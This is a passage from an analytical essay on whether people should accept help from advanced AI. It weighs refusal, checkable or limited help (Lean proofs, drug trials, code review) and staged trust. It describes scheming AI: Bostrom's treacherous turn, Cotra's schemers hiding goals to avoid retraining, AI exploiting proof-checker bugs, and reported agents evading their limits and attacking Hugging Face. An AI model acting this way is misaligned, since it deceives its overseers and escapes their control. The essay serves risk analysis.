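5. People should therefore accept no help from an advanced AI until they can verify its goals.

Someone could accept the premises of this argument and still reject its conclusion, because refusing help is useful only if it removes the danger. The AI may keep running after people refuse its help, and a rival may accept the help they turned down.

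### An AI that behaves well until it is strong

Nick Bostrom described this danger in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines years in which driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians by mistake. Accidents become rarer as engineers make the machines smarter, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general AI in a sandbox. Its behaviour improves as they make it more intelligent, so they let it out, and it then acts against them.

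Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for the case where an AI cooperates while it is weak, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough to get its way. A good record is no reassurance against this, because a scheming AI would have built up the same record. Suppose people think there is a 1 in 5 chance that an AI is misaligned. If a misaligned AI would pass every safety test just as an aligned one would, the chance is still 1 in 5 after the AI passes 1,000 tests.

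The AI need not have been pretending from the start. Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being useful, so it answers questions well and earns money. When it becomes clever enough, it realises that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better, and it hides the idea until nobody can stop it. Someone who correctly identified the AI's goal during testing might have found nothing wrong with it. To accept its help safely, people would also have to work out how the AI would pursue that goal once it had more power.

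In *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher John Danaher says Bostrom uses the treacherous turn to answer an obvious criticism of his case for doom, though Danaher expected critics to attack some of Bostrom's reasoning. One weakness is that if good behaviour never counts in an AI's favour, no record could be good enough. But tests can still provide evidence if a scheming AI sometimes gives itself away. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left written reasoning that investigators could read, although more capable systems might be harder to catch.

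### A child hiring an adult

In a guest post on the blog Cold Takes, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra compares people who train a very capable AI to an eight-year-old who has inherited a $1 trillion company. The child must hire an adult to run it, without references or a trusted grown-up to ask. Some applicants are saints, who want to look after the child's interests. Others are sycophants, who will do whatever pleases the child in the short term, or schemers, who want the company for themselves.

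The child could ask the applicants to explain their plans, but wouldn't know which plan was good. Choosing whoever made decisions most like the child's own would probably ruin the company. The child could also let each applicant run things for a while and pick the one with the best results, but a sycophant or a schemer would make sure the results looked good.

Cotra applies the idea to AI systems that develop drugs. A sycophantic AI that people reward for quick cures might secretly release germs it already understands, so that it can cure the disease quickly. A scheming AI might have become interested in physics and chemistry early in its training because they helped it design drugs. Once it realised that people would retrain it if they noticed this interest, it would design drugs as helpfully as it could, and the drugs might be excellent, until people could no longer control it. Then it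 would go back to studying physics, perhaps with huge particle colliders.

Cotra acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect and that people disagree about how far it applies. Optimists think advanced AIs may not have long-term goals, or that training will tend to produce systems that roughly share their developers' intentions. They also hope to reward AIs for reporting one another's misconduct. Pessimists expect scheming AIs to cooperate with each other instead. The Hugging Face attack gives the pessimists some support, since most of the agents active on the message board joined in. However, those agents were trying to do well in a test.

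The comparison also exaggerates how helpless people are. Mathematicians could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without understanding all of it, and a drug trial can show whether patients recover. People are much closer to the child's position when they ask an AI for advice whose results will take decades to appear.

Unlike the child, who has to hire someone, people can reject every applicant. In the treatment case, they could wait two years for human researchers to find their own treatment. So the comparison supports refusal most strongly when people have another way to get what they need.

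### No second attempt

The best-known recent case for stopping AI development is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, developers must align an AI before it is powerful enough to kill them, and the alignment must still hold once it has that power, which they can't safely test in advance.

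In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky compares building superintelligent AI to launching a space probe. Engineers can't repair a probe by hand after launch. They can build in an antenna for software updates, but the updates won't reach the probe if the antenna fails. Developers could likewise build an AI with an off switch and find that it doesn't work when they need it.

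Critics reply that people can learn from the failures of earlier systems. A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay presenting MIRI's view, estimated that three years of work with near-human AI would make an AI takeover look about a third as likely. That is one person's judgement, and a reduction of that size might not be enough. If the risk fell from 30% to 10%, it would still be far above the 1 in 40,000 threshold at which people should refuse the treatment.

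An AI might also give people a warning by trying to take over too soon. A participant in the discussion of *A non-review* suggested that an AI with only a 10% chance of success might try anyway, because it expects more powerful AIs to replace it. But if people defeated that AI, they still wouldn't know how to stop one with a 95% chance.

The case for refusing the treatment depends heavily on whether the AI could kill everyone. If it could kill at most 1 million people, and humanity could recover, people should accept the treatment at any risk below 1 in 6. They therefore need to know which situation they are in. Yudkowsky and Soares reject a wait-and-see approach because, as the If Anyone Builds It website says, "We don’t know where the critical thresholds are."

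### Why the next refusal is harder

People may soon give up driving because AI does it better. According to AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, the same could happen wherever people now use their own judgement. As AI systems became better, cheaper and faster at making decisions, people would hand more decisions to them. The systems might also use manipulation to take over decisions that nobody had given them, and eventually people would no longer control the future.

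A counterargument on the same page is that people don't generally lose power by owning software that is far better than they are at a task. A driver with a navigation app, for example, still chooses the destination. Supporters of refusal therefore have to explain why advanced AI would be different. One possible reason is that people could no longer tell whether it was producing the outcomes they wanted.

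Money also makes refusal harder. *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, by Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, cites a projection that spending on AI infrastructure and equipment could make up as much as 2.5% of US economic output in 2027. When AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, shares in AI companies fell. A government that ordered a halt would therefore have to consider investors and workers across the economy, many of whom had no part in the decision to build AI.

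But people can still refuse help later, even if accepting it now makes refusing harder. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped tests after the July incidents, and Klarna went back to hiring people when its AI assistant disappointed customers. People can also prepare to refuse later, for example by keeping the human research programme open. If the worry about future refusals had no limit, it would be a reason to reject even a spelling checker.

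### Which AI people would refuse

Few prominent supporters of refusal want to give up all AI. In *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer no and say they are worried about future systems smarter than people. *Resources for Chapter 13*, on their book's website, calls for a long worldwide ban on developing advanced AI, but *Can a technology really be stopped?* explains that people could keep modern chatbots and self-driving cars.

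They are much less willing to compromise about advanced systems. Yudkowsky told the New York Times that anything short of an effective treaty to shut AI down would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death", as reported in The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*.

MIRI researchers have drafted such a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets limits in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations used to train a model. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and allow smaller ones freely. Companies could not train another model on the scale of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, but people could go on using existing AI.

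Better algorithms let developers get a more capable AI from the same number of operations, so a limit that is safe today might become unsafe without anyone exceeding it. The draft would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) is a shorter and broader appeal from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology. It calls for a ban on developing AI that can significantly outperform everyone at almost every mental task, until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, including five Nobel laureates and the two most-cited scientists of all time. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers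 and artists call for a prohibition* quotes another signatory, Prince Harry.

Mills reported in November 2026 that some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic want their companies to stop training new models. Others would let companies use the most powerful models internally but not release them.

| Who | What they would stop | What could continue | When the ban would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Advanced AI development everywhere | Today's chatbots and self-driving cars | After a long period |
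| MIRI's draft agreement | Training above 10^24 FLOP and research towards superintelligence | Existing AI and smaller training runs | When people can develop superintelligence safely, perhaps after decades |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Developing superintelligence | Less powerful AI tools | With broad scientific agreement and strong public support |
| Some OpenAI and Anthropic employees | Training new models | Not reported | Not reported |

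All four are mainly about building AI, so none settles whether people should accept help from a system that already exists. If the AI in the treatment case were an ordinary present-day model, Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal would not stop anyone from using it.

The *Statement* would also keep a safe superintelligence banned if the public didn't want it, whereas strict refusal ends once the AI has been verified, whatever the public thinks. But the *Statement*'s requirement of "broad scientific consensus" may be easier to meet than verification, and scientists can agree and still be wrong.

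### Patients who cannot wait

Refusing AI's help also harms people. *The costs of caution*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that people would suffer or die if AI-assisted cures came later. Some commenters replied that society already accepts delays for safety, and that people don't need human-level AI to cure cancer.

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call "now or never" a false dichotomy. They too hope for the benefits of superintelligence, and want people to take the time to build it properly. This is a good answer for humanity as a whole, but not for patients who die during the ban.

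The number of such patients depends on how long people would otherwise have to wait. If human researchers took 20 years to find the treatment instead of two, refusal would lead to 2 million deaths, ten times as many. If the disaster would be extinction, the break-even probability would then rise from 1 in 40,000 to about 1 in 4,000. People who thought the risk was as high as 1% should still refuse.

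A ban with a narrow exception could save some of those patients. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), Yudkowsky wrote that he might exempt AI trained only to solve problems in biology and biotechnology. Developers could not train it on text from the internet or make it capable of talking or planning. Such a system might find the treatment with less danger of a takeover. But Yudkowsky said he would drop the exception immediately if it complicated the ban.

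MIRI's researchers acknowledge other drawbacks to their proposal. People would miss out on useful AI, the United States would lose its technological lead, and inspections might expose sensitive information. The agreement could also make authoritarian rule easier in some ways, although they think the present course carries a greater risk of it. They note that regulators guard against risks hundreds of times less likely than a 10% chance of extinction, even when far fewer people could die.

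### A refused system still exists

If a hospital refuses a treatment designed by an AI, the AI will still be running on someone's computers. The refusal protects patients if the treatment is bad, and it denies the AI any access the hospital would have given it. But it doesn't stop the AI from attacking another organisation or its owner from misusing it.

Refusing to release a system has the same limitation. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. As Anthropic told Mills, keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and the company's responsibility starts in training. Some people in the industry would still prefer to keep the most capable AI inside the companies and sell only products made with its help, but that would mainly protect outsiders.

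Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by trying to stop developers from building the system. If an AI already exists, the closest option to their position is to have its owner switch it off and secure every copy.

### When a rival accepts

A developer that refuses to build an AI may still face the danger from a rival's AI. Suppose two developers are each considering a system with a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and the risks are independent. If both go ahead, the chance of at least one disaster is

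*1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%*

If both developers refuse, the chance falls to zero. If only one does, it falls by nearly half, to 5%, unless someone else takes that developer's place.

| What happens | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Both developers go ahead | 9.75% |
| One refuses and nobody replaces it | 5% |
| One refuses and an equally risky developer replaces it | 9.75% |
| One refuses and a developer with a 10% risk replaces it | 14.5% |
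| Both refuse and nobody replaces them | 0% |

If there were an 80% chance of an equally risky replacement, refusing would lower the expected risk only from 9.75% to 8.8%. A careful developer might even make the world more dangerous by leaving the field to a careless one. AI companies can use this argument to justify staying in the race. According to MIRI's draft agreement, Elon Musk has indicated that he joined because he believed the race would happen without him. But the argument is convenient for anyone who wants to continue, and a developer that uses it should be able to explain why its own system would be safer than the replacement.

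The risks might not be independent either. If both systems shared a hidden flaw, so that they would either both fail or both work, the total risk would be 5% whether one developer went ahead or both did. One developer's refusal would then not reduce the risk.

Martin describes the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by being selfish, whatever the other does, but both would do better by cooperating. Suppose each developer counts the profit from going ahead as a gain of 6 and a disaster as a loss of 100. If both refuse, each gets 0, but if both go ahead, each can expect to lose 3.75, because the 9.75% risk of disaster outweighs the profit.

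But a developer whose rival has refused can expect to gain 1 by going ahead. If the rival has gone ahead, the developer can expect to lose 5 by refusing and 3.75 by going ahead. Both developers therefore go ahead, even though they would prefer that neither did. If a tax or a liability law reduced the profit from 6 to 4, each would do better by refusing, whatever the other did.

Countries face a similar problem. The designers of MIRI's agreement estimate that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would probably last a couple of years before someone elsewhere did. They conclude that a ban has to cover every country.

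### Attempts at joint restraint

In late July 2026, employees of the biggest AI companies published an open letter urging the US government to slow AI development so that safety and security measures could catch up, according to ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). WFTV's *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development* (2026) reports that vice presidents at Meta and Google supported the letter. The employees had good reason to ask the government for a slowdown that would apply to everyone, because a rival could overtake a company that slowed down on its own.

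In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further than most executives by writing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) also report in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned two days later, saying both companies were "gambling with our lives".

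On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow down when safety measures can't keep up. He had seen little sense in slowing AI in 2023, because that year's models couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people in significant ways. He now thought that one or two extra years before AI reached "critical levels" could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

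According to Business Standard, his plan has three stages: independent evaluators would work inside AI companies, American developers would agree on common standards, and governments would negotiate international limits. These might include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward and linked it to his own proposal for a standards body, which could test new models and eventually coordinate a slowdown.

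These executives proposed delaying some training runs and releases and then continuing, not refusing advanced AI. Martin attributes the preference for slowing over stopping to a fatalism in the industry, where people assume that someone will eventually build whatever can be built. If they are right, an indefinite ban would fail. But the assumption itself makes a ban less likely to succeed, because developers have less reason to support a ban they expect others to break.

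There is also reason to doubt that the companies would accept binding limits. In a post quoted by Curi and colleagues, New York State Assembly member Alex Bores wrote that technology companies have often said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. Anthropic's own proposed safety bill would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, according to *Frontier AI employees alarmed* in Tom's Hardware.

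The Trump administration opposed a pause. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States couldn't stop "because the Chinese won't pause", and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. The White House later accepted a promise from leading AI executives to regulate themselves. Some members of Congress wanted much more than self-regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 20-year prison sentence for anyone caught developing superintelligence. According to IBTimes UK, after Mills published the employees' warnings in November, Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the following year.

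In his remark, Bessent predicts what China would do if the United States stopped alone, but not whether China would stop under an agreement that it could check. He and MIRI's researchers both expect a lone American pause to fail, but he concludes that the United States should continue, while they conclude that it should negotiate.

Their draft would have the two governments verify each other's compliance rather than rely on trust. Training the most capable models takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, so inspectors could locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor how people use them. Each country could also gather its own intelligence about the other. The researchers admit that governments don't yet have the political will for this. They also warn that delay could make an agreement harder to enforce, because chips may spread and AI may start improving too quickly for inspectors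 to keep up.

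## Accepting help that can be checked or limited

Strict refusal rules out even a correct proof or a working drug, and supporters of conditional acceptance think this wastes good help. They would accept help only if people can check it without trusting the AI or, failing that, can limit the damage it might do.

How well people can check the help depends on what kind it is:

| Kind of help | How people check it | Time needed | What they may miss |
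|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A small program tests every step | Minutes to days | The AI proved a different statement |
| Drug | Trials compare patients who take it with patients who don't | Years | Rare or late harm |
| Software repair | Programmers read and test the code | Hours to months | Faults in code that nobody read or tested |
| Strategic advice | Experts examine the reasoning | No clear end | Whether other advice would have worked better |

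### Proofs too long to read

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check, down to the basic rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking because there are so many steps.

Human checkers can fail to settle whether a proof is correct. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson presented a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that equal spheres can't be stacked more densely than a greengrocer stacks oranges. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber*, 12 referees studied the proof for four years and could say only that they were 99% sure of it. In 2003 Hales started a project to check the proof by computer, which took until 2014.

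Checking the Riemann proof took about a day because Alpöge and Claude had already written it in Lean. Lean translates the code into a much simpler logical language, and a small program called the kernel checks the translation step by step. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor who can tell whether a company's accounts balance without knowing anything about its business.

People still have to make sure that the kernel checked the right thing. Eight days before the Riemann announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published a guide to such claims, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He suggested asking whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean.

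The Riemann proof does well on all four. People wrote the formal statement before the proof existed, as part of a project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025). The statement belongs to Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, so Claude could not choose an easier version. International Business Times reports that two independent tools confirmed that the proof matched the statement. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology documented the other checks, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. All 175,187 files compiled, and a separate rebuild on an offline machine produced an identical proof file. The proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and several checkers accepted it.

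Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib have certified the original hypothesis. Alpöge says his method also proves a more general version, which their certificate doesn't mention.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution. According to Techno-Science, the prize's conditions include a suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute had not decided whether to pay as of 4 December, according to Forshaw (2026) in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

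The check also doesn't give people an explanation, although one may come later. In October OpenAI released a 49-page proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, and a few weeks later Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he could summarise the argument in half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. People can use the result immediately if they only want to know whether a theorem is true, but they will have to wait to learn from the proof.

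### When the code proves something else

An AI can give a correct proof of the wrong statement. For example, the statement "every even prime number greater than two is a perfect square" is true because there are no such primes. A checker would accept a proof of it, but anyone who took it for a discovery about primes would be mistaken.

Before the checks on the Riemann proof finished, James Maynard put the chance that it was correct at 98 to 99%. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that he also warned that the checkers had to confirm it proved the intended hypothesis.

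This was a reasonable worry after OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts. Only about 45% came with Lean code, and OpenAI has had to retract three of the others because of a sign error. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. On the social network Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes his example of a paper that claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls impressive but which isn't the conjecture.

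OpenAI never said the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard suspects it published before some of the code was complete. Even so, a reader who saw Lean code with a paper could easily assume a computer had checked its main claim.

Xena notes that in many cases, including OpenAI's release, nobody has yet run the necessary tests systematically. A computer can do some of this work, but only someone who knows the subject can judge whether a formal statement means what the paper says in English. That was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement fits on one line and experts had already reviewed it. It would be much harder for hundreds of unfamiliar theorems, especially if the AI had also written the definitions they use.

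### Faults in the checker

The program that checks a proof can itself have faults. In July 2026, the developers of the proof checker Lean fixed a fault in its kernel that could have let a false proof pass (Lean, 2026). The fault was discovered after someone published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the disproof relied on the fault, and they issued a fix an hour after receiving the report.

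In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a short spike of such discoveries in 2026, as AI became very good at finding bugs. Some people feared that an AI asked for a difficult proof would look for a bug to exploit instead. Breitner says he has not seen an AI agent try this unless someone told it to. But the fear is plausible, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how a test worked.

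The usual safeguard is to run several checkers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in different languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. This works well against accidents, but a hostile AI might search for a separate bug in each. Breitner therefore wrote con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept an incorrect proof. According to Mint, the people checking the Riemann proof used con-leche and a similar program, con-ron, alongside ordinary checkers.

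Some specialists still expect a flawed proof to be accepted. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* announces a bet that within a year, an AI-written Lean proof of a significant result will turn out to be flawed after fooling experienced users for at least 48 hours. Sutherland put the chance that something is wrong with the Riemann proof at "approximately zero".

### Drugs and the limits of a trial

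No program can check a drug in this way, but doctors can give it to some patients and compare them with patients who don't take it. Suppose 3,000 people take the AI's treatment in a trial and it kills none of them. Doctors could then be 95% confident that it kills fewer than 1 in 1,000, using the standard rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of patients. If 10 million people then took it, as many as 10,000 could still die from it. That would be a serious harm, though much smaller than the 200,000 deaths the treatment could prevent.

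Trials are slow, but in the treatment case the human researchers' own drug would need them too, so only extra testing shortens the AI's two-year lead.

The calculation assumes that any harm is an accident and could show up in any patient at any time. A hostile designer could choose a drug that is safe until patients combine it with another medicine that people in the trial weren't allowed to take. Recruiting more patients wouldn't reveal that problem. Doctors would have to test the drug under different conditions, and they might not think of the right ones.

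Doctors would also learn only about the drug they tested. If the AI ran the factory, later batches could differ from the ones in the trial, so people would need to make the drug themselves or test samples from every batch. They would also need to analyse the results without the AI, or they would still be relying on its claims.

### Software that nobody has time to read

Programmers can sometimes prove mathematically that software works, but the proof may cover only part of what people run. kirancodes.me's *Who Watches the Watchers* describes an attempt to break a file-compression library with a proof of correctness in Lean. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software many strange inputs to make it fail. After about 19 hours and 106 million attempts, they had found four inputs that crashed the software and one memory vulnerability. The proof didn't cover Lean's runtime, the supporting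 software that runs programs written in Lean, and one of the faults was there.

Most repairs come with no proof. Programmers check them by reading the changes and running tests, and AI is making that harder by producing so much to read. By Demirer and colleagues' averages, developers submitted sets of changes for review that were about seven times as long with all three kinds of AI tool as without AI. Reviewers with no extra time would have to read faster or skip some of the code.

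Reading only a sample can work if the danger is carelessness. Suppose an AI submits 1,000 repairs, 50 of them faulty, and reviewers study 100 chosen at random. They will almost certainly come across some faulty ones and realise they need to look further. But if the AI has sabotaged a single repair, the reviewers have only a one in ten chance of even opening it.

People who want to rely on checking should therefore accept no more repairs than they can review. They might also prioritize the code that does the most damage when it fails, such as a program that handles passwords, and check other code less carefully. Limiting repairs would give attackers more time to exploit some known flaws.

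### Advice that people can't follow alone

Strategic advice is even harder to check. If an AI recommends an arms treaty and war breaks out ten years later, nobody can rerun history without the treaty to see whether the advice was bad. Experts can confirm some of what the AI says, such as how many missiles each side has, but not that the treaty was the best choice, especially if the AI understands the situation much better than they do.

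Even excellent advice can do harm. In *The Divine Move Paradox & Thinking as a Species*, Hart imagines a chess player who may ask an AI for the best move once in a game. The AI gives the best move, but it makes no sense to the player. It leads to a position so complicated that the player can't work out how to continue, and loses. With the AI's help on every later move, the player might have won, but only by giving up control of the game.

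A government could avoid becoming dependent on the AI by asking for a plan that its own officials could carry out without further help. That plan might be worse than the one the AI would otherwise recommend, and Hart points out that in some game positions, none of the moves a player can understand would win. In a similar situation, the government would have to choose between a plan it understands but expects to fail and one that makes it dependent on the AI.

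AI may improve faster at tasks people can check than at tasks they can't. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thinks the methods behind the proof should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". If he is right, people will repeatedly see AI succeed at proofs and code, and may come to trust its advice on treaties too. Success at proofs would be poor evidence that this advice is good, because people can't check strategic advice the way they check a proof.

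### Letting the AI influence fewer patients

When people can't check an AI's help, they can restrict its discretion or how much the outcome depends on it. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) models this choice for doctors consulting an AI that is either entirely on their side or entirely against them.

Suppose the doctors know that 40% of patients need a risky treatment, but don't know which ones. Treating a patient who needs it scores 1, treating a patient who doesn't scores −1, and leaving a patient untreated scores 0. Without the AI, the doctors should treat nobody, because treating everyone would score an average of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 per patient.

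They now give the AI a fact about each patient, perhaps a pattern in the heartbeat, that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. The AI reports what share of each group needs treatment, and the doctors treat any group where the reported share is at least half. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment. The AI reports this honestly, and the doctors score 0.4 per patient.

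In the worst case, the smaller group again contains everyone who needs treatment, but the AI lies. It reports that nobody in that group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, which matches the total in the doctors' records, so they notice nothing wrong. They treat the whole larger group, where nobody needs treatment, and score −0.6.

If the chance of the worst case is *a*, relying fully on the AI gives an average score of

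*(1 − a) × 0.4 − a × 0.6 = 0.4 − a*

This beats ignoring the AI only if *a* is below 40%.

But the doctors can also give the AI a fact that singles out just under 20% of patients. To get the other 80% treated, a hostile AI would have to report that at least half of that group needs treatment. That alone would be more than 40% of all patients, so the doctors would know the report was false. The AI can therefore influence only the smaller group's treatment. The doctors score about 0.2 in the best case and −0.2 in the worst, an average of 0.2 − 0.4*a*.

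| Chance of the worst case | Rely fully on the AI | Let it single out just under 20% | Ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 35% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 45% | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 60% | −0.20 | −0.04 | 0 |

The doctors should rely fully on the AI if the chance of the worst case is below a third, limit their use of it if the chance is between a third and a half, and ignore it if the chance is higher.

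The group has to be rare because the doctors' own knowledge protects everyone outside it. The less they know, the rarer it must be. If 45% of patients needed the treatment, the AI could safely single out only about 10% of patients. If close to 50% needed it, the doctors would have almost no idea whom to treat, and a hostile AI could mislead them about nearly any group.

If fewer than a third of patients need treatment, the trade-off is simpler. Letting the AI single out 10% of patients gives a score of 0.1 at best and −0.1 at worst, and 20% gives 0.2 or −0.2. Doctors who care only about the average score should rely on the AI fully if the chance of the worst case is below one half, and otherwise not at all. Limited use makes sense only if doctors have set a limit on how much harm they will risk.

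Fudenberg and Liang also show that doctors can do better by choosing what kind of information to share with the AI. Some facts might prove that a patient needs treatment but never that a patient doesn't. If the AI has only facts like these, it can't pick out a group in which nobody needs treatment, so its lies do less damage. When 30% of patients need the treatment, it is then worth making some use of the AI as long as the chance of the worst case is below about 71%, instead of 50%.

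### What the model leaves out

In the model, a treatment can harm only the patients who receive it. That is true of an unnecessary heart operation, but not of a drug that releases an infection, which could endanger everybody even if only 20% of patients were given it. The harm from one such catastrophe would far outweigh all the scores in the table.

The model also has the doctors decide only once. In practice they would see how the first patients fared before treating more, which is the basis of staged trust. An AI planning a betrayal might behave well with those patients, and the model doesn't cover that possibility either. Fudenberg and Liang list repeated decisions and AIs that are only partly aligned as subjects for later work.

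Doctors catch the AI's larger lies only because they already know from their records that 40% of patients need the treatment. They wouldn't have such good records for a new drug. Nobody has taken it yet, so people would have to gather that knowledge in a trial.

### Limits that are worth their price

Limiting help makes an offer safer in one sense if fewer people could be hurt, but it doesn't always make the offer more worthwhile. Suppose again that the AI's treatment would save 200,000 lives and could kill at most 1 million people, which makes the break-even probability 1 in 6. If only a fifth of patients receive it, it would save 40,000 lives and could kill at most 200,000 people, so the break-even probability is still 1 in 6.

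A limit changes the decision when it reduces the possible loss by more than it reduces the benefit. Fudenberg and Liang's doctors gain from restricting the AI because they give up half of the best-case score but avoid two-thirds of the worst-case loss. In the treatment case, people could switch the AI off once it had supplied the recipe and have their own staff make the drug. They would lose little of the benefit, and the AI could no longer tamper with the factory.

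People also need to check that the limits work, since OpenAI's agents got around their own before they attacked Hugging Face. Anyone who accepts an offer because the loss is "capped" should be able to explain what enforces the cap and how they would notice if it failed.

### An AI that answers but doesn't act

People can also limit an AI by building it only to answer questions. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose such a system, called Scientist AI, which would try to explain the world without pursuing goals in it.

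The design has two parts. A world model would produce theories that could explain the available data, and an inference system would use those theories to answer questions. Both would keep track of uncertainty. If two theories fitted the evidence equally well but only one implied that a drug damaged the liver, the system should report a substantial chance of damage instead of answering confidently from one theory.

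In the treatment case, Scientist AI could suggest compounds and estimate how likely each was to work or cause harm. People would then make the drug and run the trials. They would do without an AI that could carry out the laboratory work, run the factory or respond to an emergency while everyone was asleep. A company using Scientist AI might therefore fall behind a rival whose AI could do these things.

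To recover some of this lost help, Bengio and colleagues suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail for AI agents. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the chance was too high. The limit would have to be very strict because agents take many actions. If each action carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 actions would be 63%. The guardrail would also have to be right about dangers its developers had never seen.

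The paper is a proposal, and whether developers could build a very capable system that didn't acquire goals is an open question. Even if they succeeded, people would act on its answers. Someone could ask which steps would most quickly bankrupt a rival, carry them out, and ask again. A simple program could automate this, turning the question-answering system into an agent. Correct answers can also be dangerous, because an accurate recipe for a weapon is more useful to an attacker than a wrong one.

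An AI that only answers questions gives people a chance to stop before anything happens. This protects them only to the extent that they use that chance, and some of the staff who approved the Starbucks "Tank Day" promotion did not. If a health ministry asked an AI 500 questions a day and followed every answer, the AI would in practice be running the ministry, even without the power to act.

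## Extending trust in stages

A ministry that followed every answer from an AI would hand over its work without anyone having decided to. Supporters of staged trust want people to make that decision deliberately and gradually. They would give an AI a small job, see how it does, and expand the job only if the evidence is good. As in conditional acceptance, people ask whether they can check or limit each piece of help. But they also take the AI's past conduct into account, so staged trust depends heavily on how much they can infer from a good record.

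### Four levels of permission

One way to divide up the treatment case is this:

| Level | What the AI may do | Reason to move it up | Reason to move it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Suggest compounds for researchers to test | Its suggestions hold up in experiments it had no part in | Its reports don't match the experiments |
| Supervised action | Order materials and run experiments, with a person approving each step | Approvers who study the steps closely find nothing wrong | It misdescribes a step or tries one that nobody approved |
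| Limited independent action | Run one laboratory on a fixed budget, with a weekly review | It keeps to its limits even when breaking them would help it finish | It uses its access for another purpose |
| Wide independent action | Run the factory and choose the suppliers | (Top level) | Any of the above, or people find they could no longer replace it |

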